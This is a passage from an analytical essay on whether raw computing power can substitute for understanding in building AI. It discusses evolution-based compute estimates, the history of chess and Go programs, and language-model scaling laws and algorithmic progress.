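Engineers could reduce the computation much further by starting later in the history of brains. Suppose they began with the equivalent of an ape's brain from 10 million years ago, and simulated 10 million years of evolution in a population of 10 million such creatures with 10¹¹ neurons each. That would take 10²⁵ neuron-years instead of 10³⁴. At 1 FLOPS per neuron, it comes to 3 × 10³² FLOP, or about 4,500 years on Colossus 2, and fairly modest improvements to the search could make it feasible. But nobody knows how to build an ape's brain, so engineers would first have to learn how by some other means.

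Blind mutation is also a poor way to search. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the critics Ahuja and Schmidt cover, considered evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he would cut the evolution anchor's weight in Cotra's model from 10 per cent to 3. Gradient descent takes much less computing, but a builder who uses it is no longer searching blindly.

### Who pays for the environment?

The figures so far cover only brains. Evolution also had a planet to test them on, which a simulation would have to compute. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that Cotra had counted the computation needed to simulate neurons but not the complex environment around them, and that this could make her figure too low by many orders of magnitude.

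He suggested two yardsticks. The computer game Minecraft runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS, and a scientific simulation of the atmosphere used a machine capable of 4 × 10¹³ FLOPS. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated the computing needed to run each for a billion years and got 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both are negligible compared with 10⁴¹.

But the Minecraft figure covers one copy of the game on one home computer, and Cotra's calculation includes 10²¹ animals. If each animal needed its own copy, simulating the environments would take 50 million times as much computing as simulating the brains, and the total would be about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The actual amount would depend on how many animals could share a world and how detailed that world had to be. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate this, but gave up after finding no reliable way to decide how much detail evolution needs.

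A blogger called Meandering Moose proposed an extreme approach, simulating every atom in every organism, and estimated that it would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP, assuming one FLOPS per atom. Ahuja and Schmidt thought one FLOPS was far too low. Shulman and Bostrom considered this kind of pessimism implausible, because an artificial environment that rewarded abstract reasoning would probably be a better place to evolve intelligence than a copy of nature. They seem right that simulating atoms is unnecessary, though nobody has shown that a simple environment would be enough. Putting the creatures into robot bodies would avoid the simulation, but robots move in real time, so the important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

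The researcher Ege Erdil instead treated the Earth as a computer with a fixed energy supply. The planet receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules from the Sun each year. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information, and at 3 kelvin the Sun's yearly supply would be enough for 10⁴⁷ erasures. Erdil then lowered this figure for four reasons. The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than 3 kelvin, so each erasure takes more energy. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures. Physical systems use far more energy than the theoretical minimum, and most of the Sun's energy has nothing to do with evolution. His final estimate was about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ in a billion years.

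Ahuja and Schmidt repeated the calculation using the energy that human brains and bodies need for each operation instead of the theoretical minimum, which reduced the result to between 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. This is close to Cotra's answer, though the inputs are almost entirely different. The estimate limits how much computing animals could have done, but not what a replay would require, because simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself.

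### The selection effect

All these estimates assume that one planet's worth of evolution is enough to produce intelligence, and the evidence for that is weaker than it seems. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with the possibility that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Either way, every species intelligent enough to ask how common intelligence is will find that evolution produced it on their own planet. Because of this observation selection effect, a species' own existence is weak evidence of how often evolution succeeds.

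Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence in bats and dolphins is good evidence that it isn't that hard. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because nobody lives on a planet where intelligence never evolved. If intelligence evolved on Earth only through great luck, a faithful replay of Earth's history would almost certainly not produce it, and AI builders would have to simulate a great many planets.

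Some evidence avoids the problem. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever on separate branches. Human existence didn't depend on any of this, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving a fairly clever animal from a primitive nervous system is probably not very hard. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and the luck might have come earlier, if that ancestor's nervous system happened to be easy to extend. Octopuses also don't show that the last stretch to human intelligence is easy.

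The timing of evolution also suggests that intelligence did not need hundreds of hard steps, meaning steps that would each normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ, so if intelligence needs many of them and still evolves, it will usually do so near the end of that period. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. If intelligence needed seven hard steps, it would have appeared this early on only about 21 per cent of the planets where it evolved (0.8⁷), and with hundreds of steps, on almost none. The same model implies that there has probably been at most one hard step since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six million years ago. *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball, 2025) describes recent research suggesting that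 the supposed hard steps may not have been so improbable.

How much we can conclude from this evidence depends partly on an unresolved philosophical dispute. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of their kind. The evidence from octopuses and timing then gives moderate support to the view that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should also favour theories on which more observers exist. There would be enormously more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so this rule makes it almost certain that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who follows the rule should keep that conclusion even if the other evidence were a trillion trillion to one against it, which many people will take as a reason to distrust the rule.

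Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil estimated the correction using Robin Hanson's model of expanding alien civilisations, in which about one planet in 10²⁰ produces such a civilisation and evolution must complete about six hard steps (plausibly 3 to 12). One long search achieves more than many short ones, so multiplying the compute by 10²⁰ would overstate the correction. With six hard steps, running ten times longer makes success a million times more likely, so making up a factor of 10²⁰ takes only about 3.3 extra orders of magnitude of compute (20 ÷ 6). The figure is 1.7 with 12 steps and 6.7 with 3. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which puts the evolution anchor between 10⁴¹ and 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

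He also gave a reason why the correction might be zero. The abilities that matter for general intelligence may all have appeared in the last 10 million years, while Hanson's model puts hard steps about 300 million years apart, so evolving those abilities probably involved little luck. This helps only builders who don't have to repeat the earlier steps. They can certainly skip multicellular life, but it is much less clear that they can skip the evolution of an extensible nervous system.

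### An upper bound or a forecast?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay whose title calls biology-inspired forecasting "the trick that never works". According to a guide from Epoch AI, Cotra's framework treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. It starts from the algorithms of 2020 and assumes that they improve gradually. In Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, Yudkowsky replied that progress comes from changes of approach, such as the invention of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. A vast amount of compute could not have turned the 1960s chatbot ELIZA into GPT-3. He argued that the system that eventually succeeds will probably use methods nobody has thought of yet, so forecasters can't predict when it will arrive from the computation performed by worms and insects. He expected new methods to bring AI much sooner than the anchors suggested,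 and wanted forecasters to discard the anchors.

The blogger Scott Alexander compared the method to a Victorian scientist predicting the date of the first spaceship from the trend in the size of ships. The scientist assumes a spaceship must be as big as the Moon, because the Moon already travels through space. Size can be measured, but a forecast based on it misses the invention of the rocket.

The main reply is that the evolution anchor was meant as an upper bound on the computation needed, not as a prediction of a date. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's report but still finds it useful. If blind evolution produced intelligence with a certain amount of computation, people who can plan and learn from their mistakes should need no more. Yudkowsky's point about better methods is compatible with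 this, since a better method would only lower the requirement. Cotra expected improved algorithms to reduce the evolution anchor to about 10³⁶ FLOP by 2100, still seven orders of magnitude more than Colossus 2 could perform in a year.

The reply works against Yudkowsky, but the bound is soft, because simulating the environment or an unfavorable answer to the selection problem could push the computing needed for a blind search above 10⁴¹ FLOP. The bound supports premise 1, that hardware can in principle substitute for understanding, but it is so high that premise 2 would be very hard to satisfy by blind search.

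Carl Shulman and another commenter, Vanessa, gave Yudkowsky a different reply, arguing that researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of compute fairly quickly, so new approaches tend to follow soon after the hardware that makes them practical. If they are right, growth in computing power also shortens the wait for a better method, and a civilisation would probably find a way to build intelligence with less computing long before it could run a blind search of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

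## Did crude, compute-heavy programs beat carefully designed ones in chess and Go?

Chess and Go offer a small-scale test of whether crude systems come first. Programs have played both games for decades, and researchers know roughly what hardware many of them used. The Elo scale measures their strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75 per cent of the time. Garry Kasparov was rated about 2,850 when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997.

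### Deep Blue

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on, then scores each position where it stops. It then works backwards, assuming each side will pick its best move. A shortcut called alpha-beta search avoids much of this work. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can drop that move without checking the other replies.

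Deep Blue spread this search over a 30-processor IBM supercomputer and 480 custom chess chips. One processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the others, which searched a few moves further. Each processor then passed positions to its own 16 chips, which searched the last few moves, scored the results and sent the scores back up the chain. According to the design team's slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, the machine examined an average of 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in a three-minute move. A single chip could examine about 2.5 million a second, so the machine ran at a sixth of its chips' combined speed.

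The Deep Blue project started as something close to a brute-force experiment. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that with an earlier machine, Deep Thought, he wanted to see what would happen if he made a computer like Belle, a champion of the early 1980s, a thousand times faster. The Deep Blue team expected each tenfold increase in speed to add 200 rating points. A thousandfold increase would then add 600, roughly the gap between an ordinary master and the world champion.

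By the time they designed Deep Blue's chips, the builders no longer put speed first. The design philosophy in their Hot Chips slides begins with "Chip speed is secondary". They wanted to include every evaluation term (a scored feature of a position, such as king safety) they could find in chess books, and to add more for every known weakness of computer players. In their tests, a single chip running at between a fifth and a tenth of its normal speed still beat commercial chess programs. Deep Blue therefore combined brute-force search with a great deal of hand-made chess knowledge. The researchers who dismissed it as brute force overlooked that knowledge, and so does Sutton when he calls it "a simpler, search-based approach".

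Over the history of computer chess, playing strength has closely followed computing power. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared 31 programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in strength. Design contributed more than the remaining 12 per cent, because programs became better designed as computers became faster, and a comparison that measures only hardware counts some of the gains from design as gains from hardware. Separating the two effects requires running a well-designed program on a slow computer.

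### Modern chess programs on old computers

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimated how well Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional chess programs without a neural network, would have played on older computers. Hippke ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish, slower versions of itself and a series of older programs, varying how many positions Stockfish could examine. He then worked out which old processors could have examined that many in the time allowed. Stockfish would have matched Kasparov's rating on a 486 desktop computer from 1994, three years before the supercomputer Deep Blue beat him. Hippke put the hardware overhang in chess at about ten years of progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in computing power.

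He repeated the exercise in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using measurements of Stockfish's speed on old processors instead of a general speed rating, which moved the date to 1997. Ordinary desktop programs of the day didn't reach Kasparov's level until about 2006.

Hippke's numbers suggest that a good enough program might have matched Kasparov on a home computer several years before 1997. Stockfish had a rating of 2,977 when it examined 136,500 positions a move, and a 386 desktop computer from 1989 could run it at about 1,000 positions a second. At Deep Blue's three minutes a move, that is 180,000 positions, enough for a rating of about 3,000. The estimate is rough, because a 1989 computer had very little memory and the ratings come from games between programs, not against people. Still, it seems safe to say that such a program could have matched him by 1997.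 Stockfish would have needed to examine less than 1/200,000 as many positions as Deep Blue, although it does more work on each one.

In chess, the crude system came first. IBM reached the goal with custom hardware about nine years before desktop programs did and almost two decades before Stockfish 8 appeared. This is a fairly clear example of premise 3, the claim that enough hardware will exist before the understanding does.

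However, a 1994 programmer would have struggled to write Stockfish 8, even though a 1994 computer might have run it well. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of very fast games, which takes modern hardware. Moravec argued in 1976 that fast computers help researchers find better methods, and Stockfish is a good example. Some of what looks like superior design in Stockfish is the result of computing its developers did earlier.

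The opposite experiment is to run an old program on a new computer. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke played Rebel 6, from a family of programs that had been among the world's strongest, against a current Stockfish on the same machine. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so he couldn't tell how much extra computing it needed to match Stockfish. He then compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times the computing power to play as well as the newer one, while a good desktop processor had become only about eight times faster. He concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 per cent of the improvement over those eight years and better programming the rest. He tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

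Faster hardware is a much better substitute for good design at low levels of play than at high ones. When Hippke halved the number of positions Stockfish could examine, its rating fell by 335 points at the bottom of the range he tested and by 14 at the top. A very strong program hardly gains from a faster computer, so its builders have to find a better method.

### From AlphaGo to KataGo

Deep Blue's approach would not have worked for Go. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go, so a search that tries every move can look only a few moves ahead. Nobody had a good formula for scoring a Go position either. Progress came in 2006 from Monte Carlo tree search, a new method that plays out many simulated games from the current position and spends more time on the moves that have done well so far.

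AlphaGo, built by the London laboratory DeepMind, added two neural networks to this search. One learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing, and the other learned to estimate who was winning. The program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and an improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, in March 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that the match against Lee took 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue used.

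AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with a single untrained network that made random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how it learned. The program played against itself, and before each move it searched ahead, which usually led to a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. Each improved network made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

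The team also compared the main versions in a tournament, with five seconds per move. The processors listed are the ones the programs ran on during games, either graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's own AI chips (TPUs).

| Version | Hardware for playing | Elo | Learned from human games? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | Yes |
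| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | No |

The programs became about 2,000 points stronger while the hardware they needed for a game shrank. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) credits the change of algorithm for most of the gain in power and efficiency. The experiments support this, since replacing the old type of network with a newer one added more than 600 points and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

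The paper gives the hardware for one self-play machine but not the number of machines used for training. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates from the number of games and the 0.4 seconds spent on each move that the three-day run used 6,380 TPUs, equivalent to one TPU running for about 52 years. It puts the cost of repeating the paper's experiments at around $35 million. The final version in the table trained for 40 days and played 29 million games with a network twice as deep, so it must have taken roughly 12 times as much computing as the three-day run. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports that training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero.

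DeepMind then removed most of what was specific to Go. AlphaZero used one method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and was given only the rules of each. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero's practice games were generated on 5,000 TPUs. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

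The amount of compute used to train AlphaZero at Go is uncertain. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, noticed that the first version of the paper gives a training time of 34 hours while the journal version gives 13 days, and asked whether one was a typo. With 5,000 TPUs, those times come to 19 and 178 TPU-years.

KataGo showed that a better design could greatly reduce this computing. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, kept AlphaZero's basic method and trained KataGo on fewer than 30 GPUs for 19 days, a total of 1.4 GPU-years. It beat ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which had taken about 74 GPU-years to train. The computing needed fell about 50-fold in less than two years. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), the AI researcher Eric Jang puts the reduction at 40-fold and says that most Go players who practise against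 an AI now use KataGo.

Wu measured where some of the saving came from by removing one improvement at a time and training again for two days. Four improvements would work in other games too, and together they made training about 3.6 times as efficient. One of them was to search thoroughly on only a quarter of the moves and play the rest quickly, which gave the network more finished games to learn from. The other two used knowledge of Go and contributed another factor of 2.6. Wu gave the network a few hand-made features, such as whether a group of stones was in danger of a particular kind of capture. He also had it predict who would own each point on the board at the end, so that after a loss it could learn which area it had misjudged. All six improvements come to about a ninefold saving, and the short tests left a further factor of more than five unexplained. Wu suspected that some of the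 techniques help more in longer runs, and that differences in engineering account for part of the rest.

KataGo's supporters used the better method to build a stronger player, rather than stopping at one that took less compute to train. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's later networks trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as long as the original. The paper also describes opponents that were trained specifically to exploit KataGo's mistakes and beat it. A program can be far stronger than any human in normal play and still have weaknesses that its training never exposed.

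### Was AlphaZero cruder than the programs it beat?

AlphaZero was cruder than Stockfish in the sense that it contained less human knowledge. Experts had spent decades refining the features and weights that programs like Stockfish use to judge a position, and AlphaZero had none of them. It was also cruder in this sense than the original AlphaGo, which started by imitating human players.

AlphaZero searched much more selectively than Stockfish or Deep Blue. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its neural network directed it to a few promising moves. Silver and colleagues called this "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". Deep Blue had examined 2,500 times as many positions a second as AlphaZero.

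But AlphaZero did far more calculation than Stockfish, even though it examined fewer positions. A network of AlphaZero's size performs about 1.5 billion multiplications to evaluate one chess position, so evaluating 80,000 positions a second takes about 120 trillion multiplications a second. Stockfish ran on 64 ordinary processor threads, which could do only a small fraction of that. AlphaZero had also used thousands of chips during training.

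AlphaZero therefore needed both powerful hardware and new design ideas. Its builders replaced knowledge of chess with knowledge of how to make a program learn, which was new and hard to find. Deep Blue's programmers could not have built it with more chips alone, and it would have been of little use to them on the computers of 1997. Hippke found that on old processors, Leela Chess Zero, a program of the same type, needed about twice the computing power of Stockfish 8 to reach the same level.

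### The bitter lesson

Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson" in March 2019, fifteen months after AlphaZero. He argued that computing keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if their computers will stay the same. They build their own knowledge of the problem into their programs, which always helps at first and satisfies them. In his view, this later stops helping and even gets in the way, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead. He saw the same pattern in computer vision and in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

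AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence that crude, compute-heavy programs beat carefully designed ones. DeepMind trained one copy of its network through self-play and another on human games. The copy trained on human games played better at first and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught one beat it within 24 hours of training. KataGo is weaker evidence against this claim than it seems. The knowledge of Go that Wu built into it was equivalent to a 2.6-fold increase in computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, faster hardware would make up that difference in less than three years.

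Chess fits Sutton's lesson less well. Deep Blue won with both search and chess knowledge, and the strongest programs kept using hand-made evaluation for 20 years afterwards. Sutton can reply that he was talking about the long run, and AlphaZero did eventually win. That makes the lesson hard to refute, since any hand-built program that is still winning may lose later.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), objecting that people still have to design the networks, and that this design contains a good deal of human insight into the problem. AlphaGo supports him too. Its type of network applies the same calculation at every point of the board, which suits Go because the rules are the same everywhere. People also designed the network changes that gained AlphaGo 1,200 points. Sutton never denied that people must invent the learning methods, and his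 lesson is about which kind of knowledge lasts.

Sutton's account also supports the brute-force argument less than people often suppose. In his account, systems full of human knowledge come first, and general, compute-heavy ones overtake them later. This happened in Go, and it is the reverse of premise 3. A supporter of the argument can answer that general intelligence has no successful hand-built system to overtake, because nobody knows what knowledge to put in. This may well be true, but the history of board games can't establish it.

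### Games and other problems

Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, and AlphaZero depended on both features. The exact rules let a computer simulate millions of games perfectly, using almost nothing but computing power. The result of each game then showed whether the program had done well, without human judgement. Running a company or doing original research offers neither exact rules nor a clear winner. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million practice games had been a one-hour real-world trial, a single robot would have needed about 560 years to complete them.

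The economist Brad DeLong accepts that computing and general methods have kept winning, but asks in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025) which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the pattern to hold, and what people should do about the others. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) made a related objection to experiments like Hippke's, arguing that chess is far from a typical problem in AI. Another participant had defended the choice of chess for its unusually long history and unusually clear measures of performance. The commenter replied that such a long history implies unusually slow progress.

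The objection applies more to AlphaZero's method than to large-scale learning in general. Language models learn from text people have already written, so they can start learning without a simulator, and they now do well at many tasks that have no fixed rules. But the games also show that a general method can produce narrow systems. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, AlphaZero's design worked for three games, but each needed its own training run, and a network that had mastered chess could not play Go well.

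## Does today's AI owe more to computing power or to better design?

Language models are a better test of the brute-force argument than board games, because they are general and their builders can measure progress very finely. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers turn these predictions into a score by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave one correct token a probability of 50 per cent and another 10 per cent, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 2.30, and the average is 1.50. This average is called the model's loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

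Training now has two main stages. Pretraining lowers the model's loss on a huge amount of text. Reinforcement learning then has the model attempt tasks, such as mathematics problems, and adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Developers can use more compute in either stage, but people who argue about "scaling" often mean only pretraining.

### What ten times the compute buys

The best-known scaling law comes from a DeepMind team, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

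L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss left with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from finite text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly those two terms shrink as N and D grow. The team trained more than 400 models and estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

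Chinchilla, the model built to test the law, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. If the builders had ten times the compute and divided it equally between a larger network and more text, N and D would each grow by a factor of 3.16, the square root of ten. The table shows the result of doing this once and then again.

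| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the floor E | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 1.865 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.814 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.07, which removes 29 per cent of the loss above the floor. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from 14.4 to 15.5 per cent. The second tenfold increase takes ten times as much additional compute as the first and lowers the loss by only 0.05. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 100 times the compute.

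This may be a better trade than it looks, because small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do. The formula predicts only the loss, and nobody had a theory connecting the two. The Don't Worry About the Vase post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "not one soul upon the Earth" predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Builders could therefore forecast a much larger model's loss quite accurately without knowing what the model would be able to do, which is roughly the position Moravec expected them to be in.

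### How the laws have changed

Two years before Chinchilla, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan, suggested spending most additional compute on larger networks. With ten times the compute, builders would make the network 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, used about the same compute and performed better.

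According to the 2022 formula, Gopher's builders would have needed about three and a half times Chinchilla's compute to match Chinchilla if they had kept their old balance of parameters and text. Knowing how to divide the compute therefore had the same effect as adding a substantial amount of hardware. This design knowledge was unusual because the team found it by training hundreds of models and fitting curves to the results, and it didn't explain how the models worked.

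The 2022 law is also out of date in several respects. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), re-estimated the constants and found that the published ones fitted the original team's data badly. With the new constants, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. Builders also stopped following the recommended balance, because it minimises only the compute used in training. A smaller network is cheaper to run, so a company with many users will train one on far more text than recommended. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put this "overtraining" at up to 100 times for frontier models.

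The largest qualification is that the formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which seems to have its own scaling pattern. Microsoft AI (2026) describes "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps" in the reinforcement learning of its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. Log-linear means that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same amount to the score, so here too steady gains require exponentially more training.

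### Dividing the credit

If researchers know how loss falls as compute grows, they can estimate how much further it fell because methods improved. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* did this by fitting a scaling law to 231 models, with a term for methods becoming more efficient over time. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012, though the data were consistent with anything from 5 to 14 months. Larger training runs still contributed more than better methods, accounting for an estimated 60 to 95 per cent of recent improvement.

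The study couldn't identify the methods responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find them, starting from an estimate that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models became. The innovations they tested accounted for a factor of less than 10, and a search of other studies added less than another factor of 10. Combined, that is a factor of less than 100, which leaves more than 99 per cent of the estimated gain unexplained.

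They found most of it by repeating the comparison at several sizes. The transformer had only a modest advantage over the older LSTM network in small training runs, but the advantage grew as compute increased. For the largest runs of 2023, they estimated that this and the other gains came to a factor of 6,930, mostly from the move from LSTMs to transformers. That estimate is extrapolated from smaller runs, since nobody has trained an LSTM on the scale of GPT-4.

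A hypothetical example shows how a small difference can become so large. Two methods have the same error at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Every further tenfold increase in compute cuts the old method's error by 10 per cent and the new method's by 12 per cent. Even if neither method is improved, the old one needs 1.6 times as much compute to match the new one at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 12 times as much at 10²³ and about 50 times as much at 10²⁶.

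In such a case, there is no single answer to how much is due to compute and how much to design, because the new design achieves almost nothing without the hardware and the hardware achieves much less without the design. The trade-off introduced earlier (compute × algorithmic efficiency = constant) treats efficiency as a fixed property of a method, but a transformer's efficiency varies with the amount of compute. This also weakens premise 1, that hardware can substitute for understanding, because someone who keeps the crude method falls further behind the new design as they buy more machines.

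In a newer experiment, Patel and Han divided the gains differently, between better training text and better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly documented recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in text made training 12 times as efficient, while six years of improvements in models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were nearly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient. If the compute needed for the same performance had halved every eight months, training would have become about 500 times as efficient.

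Gundlach's results would lead us to expect the gap between 44 and 500, though the two studies measured different things. Patel and Han's largest runs used a fifty-millionth of the compute that trained Grok 4. They warn against concluding that work on models mattered little, because they think its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable at all. As networks and clusters of chips grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and communication slows training down. Much research consists of removing these obstacles. They compare small models to sailboats, which can carry only the most valuable cargo, and large ones to container ships.

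Improvements in training text don't fit neatly under either computing power or design. In 2019 a typical collection held about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. By 2025 researchers were filtering copies of the whole web with programs trained to recognise useful pages. Inventing those filters took design work, but Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that much of this progress looks like something automated researchers could find by repeatedly changing the text, training a model and checking whether its score goes up. Design of that kind uses a lot of computing power and doesn't need much theory.

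Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how the same effect distorts a company's own measurements. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports that its methods became more than three times as efficient. But if it tested the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, it might find that the old methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the smaller model, which is only a 2.5-fold gain. The rest of the reported gain appeared because the company had bought more hardware. Davidson thinks the distortion is small if companies make the comparison every few months, but it is very large over a decade, as in Gundlach's case.

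### Do good ideas wait for hardware?

Hanson proposed an explanation for this pattern years before anyone measured it. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that hardware advances seem to drive most software innovation. He thought good ideas are available but "must usually wait until hardware is cheap enough to ...". He had been an AI researcher for nine years, until 20 years before the review, and wrote that he never saw the choice of architecture (the overall plan of a system) make a huge difference in that time.

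Gundlach's measurements suggest that Hanson could have been right that design choices seemed to matter little, but wrong to expect that to continue. On the computers of the early 1990s, the choice between designs such as an LSTM and a transformer might well have looked unimportant. It became important once training runs were large enough.

If Hanson is right, people who expect software to keep up with hardware have a good reason to. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, found that much of the optimism about human-level AI rested on the claims that computers would match the brain in 20 to 30 years and that "software will not lag far behind". But Hanson's view is a problem for premise 3, that enough hardware will exist before the understanding does. If several workable ideas already exist and lack only hardware, the one that needs the least hardware will succeed first, and it will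 usually be the best of them, not the crudest. His view helps the brute-force argument only if those ideas are themselves crude, as a supporter might say of neural networks, whose basic procedure is decades old.

The Chinchilla result is a modest counterexample to Hanson. The hardware to train models with a better balance of parameters and text existed in 2020, but developers wasted some of it for two years because nobody had run the right experiment.

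### The loss record of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published its own record of pretraining loss, which outsiders had previously had to estimate. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that companies should use such figures in shared safety standards. Few statements from inside a leading company come closer to the brute-force view than its account of how OpenAI builds AI. Pachocki wrote that the company's techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process" than ordinary software development: training a network to compress or predict a very large body of data. The work might look like ordinary software from a distance because there is a different technique for each ability.

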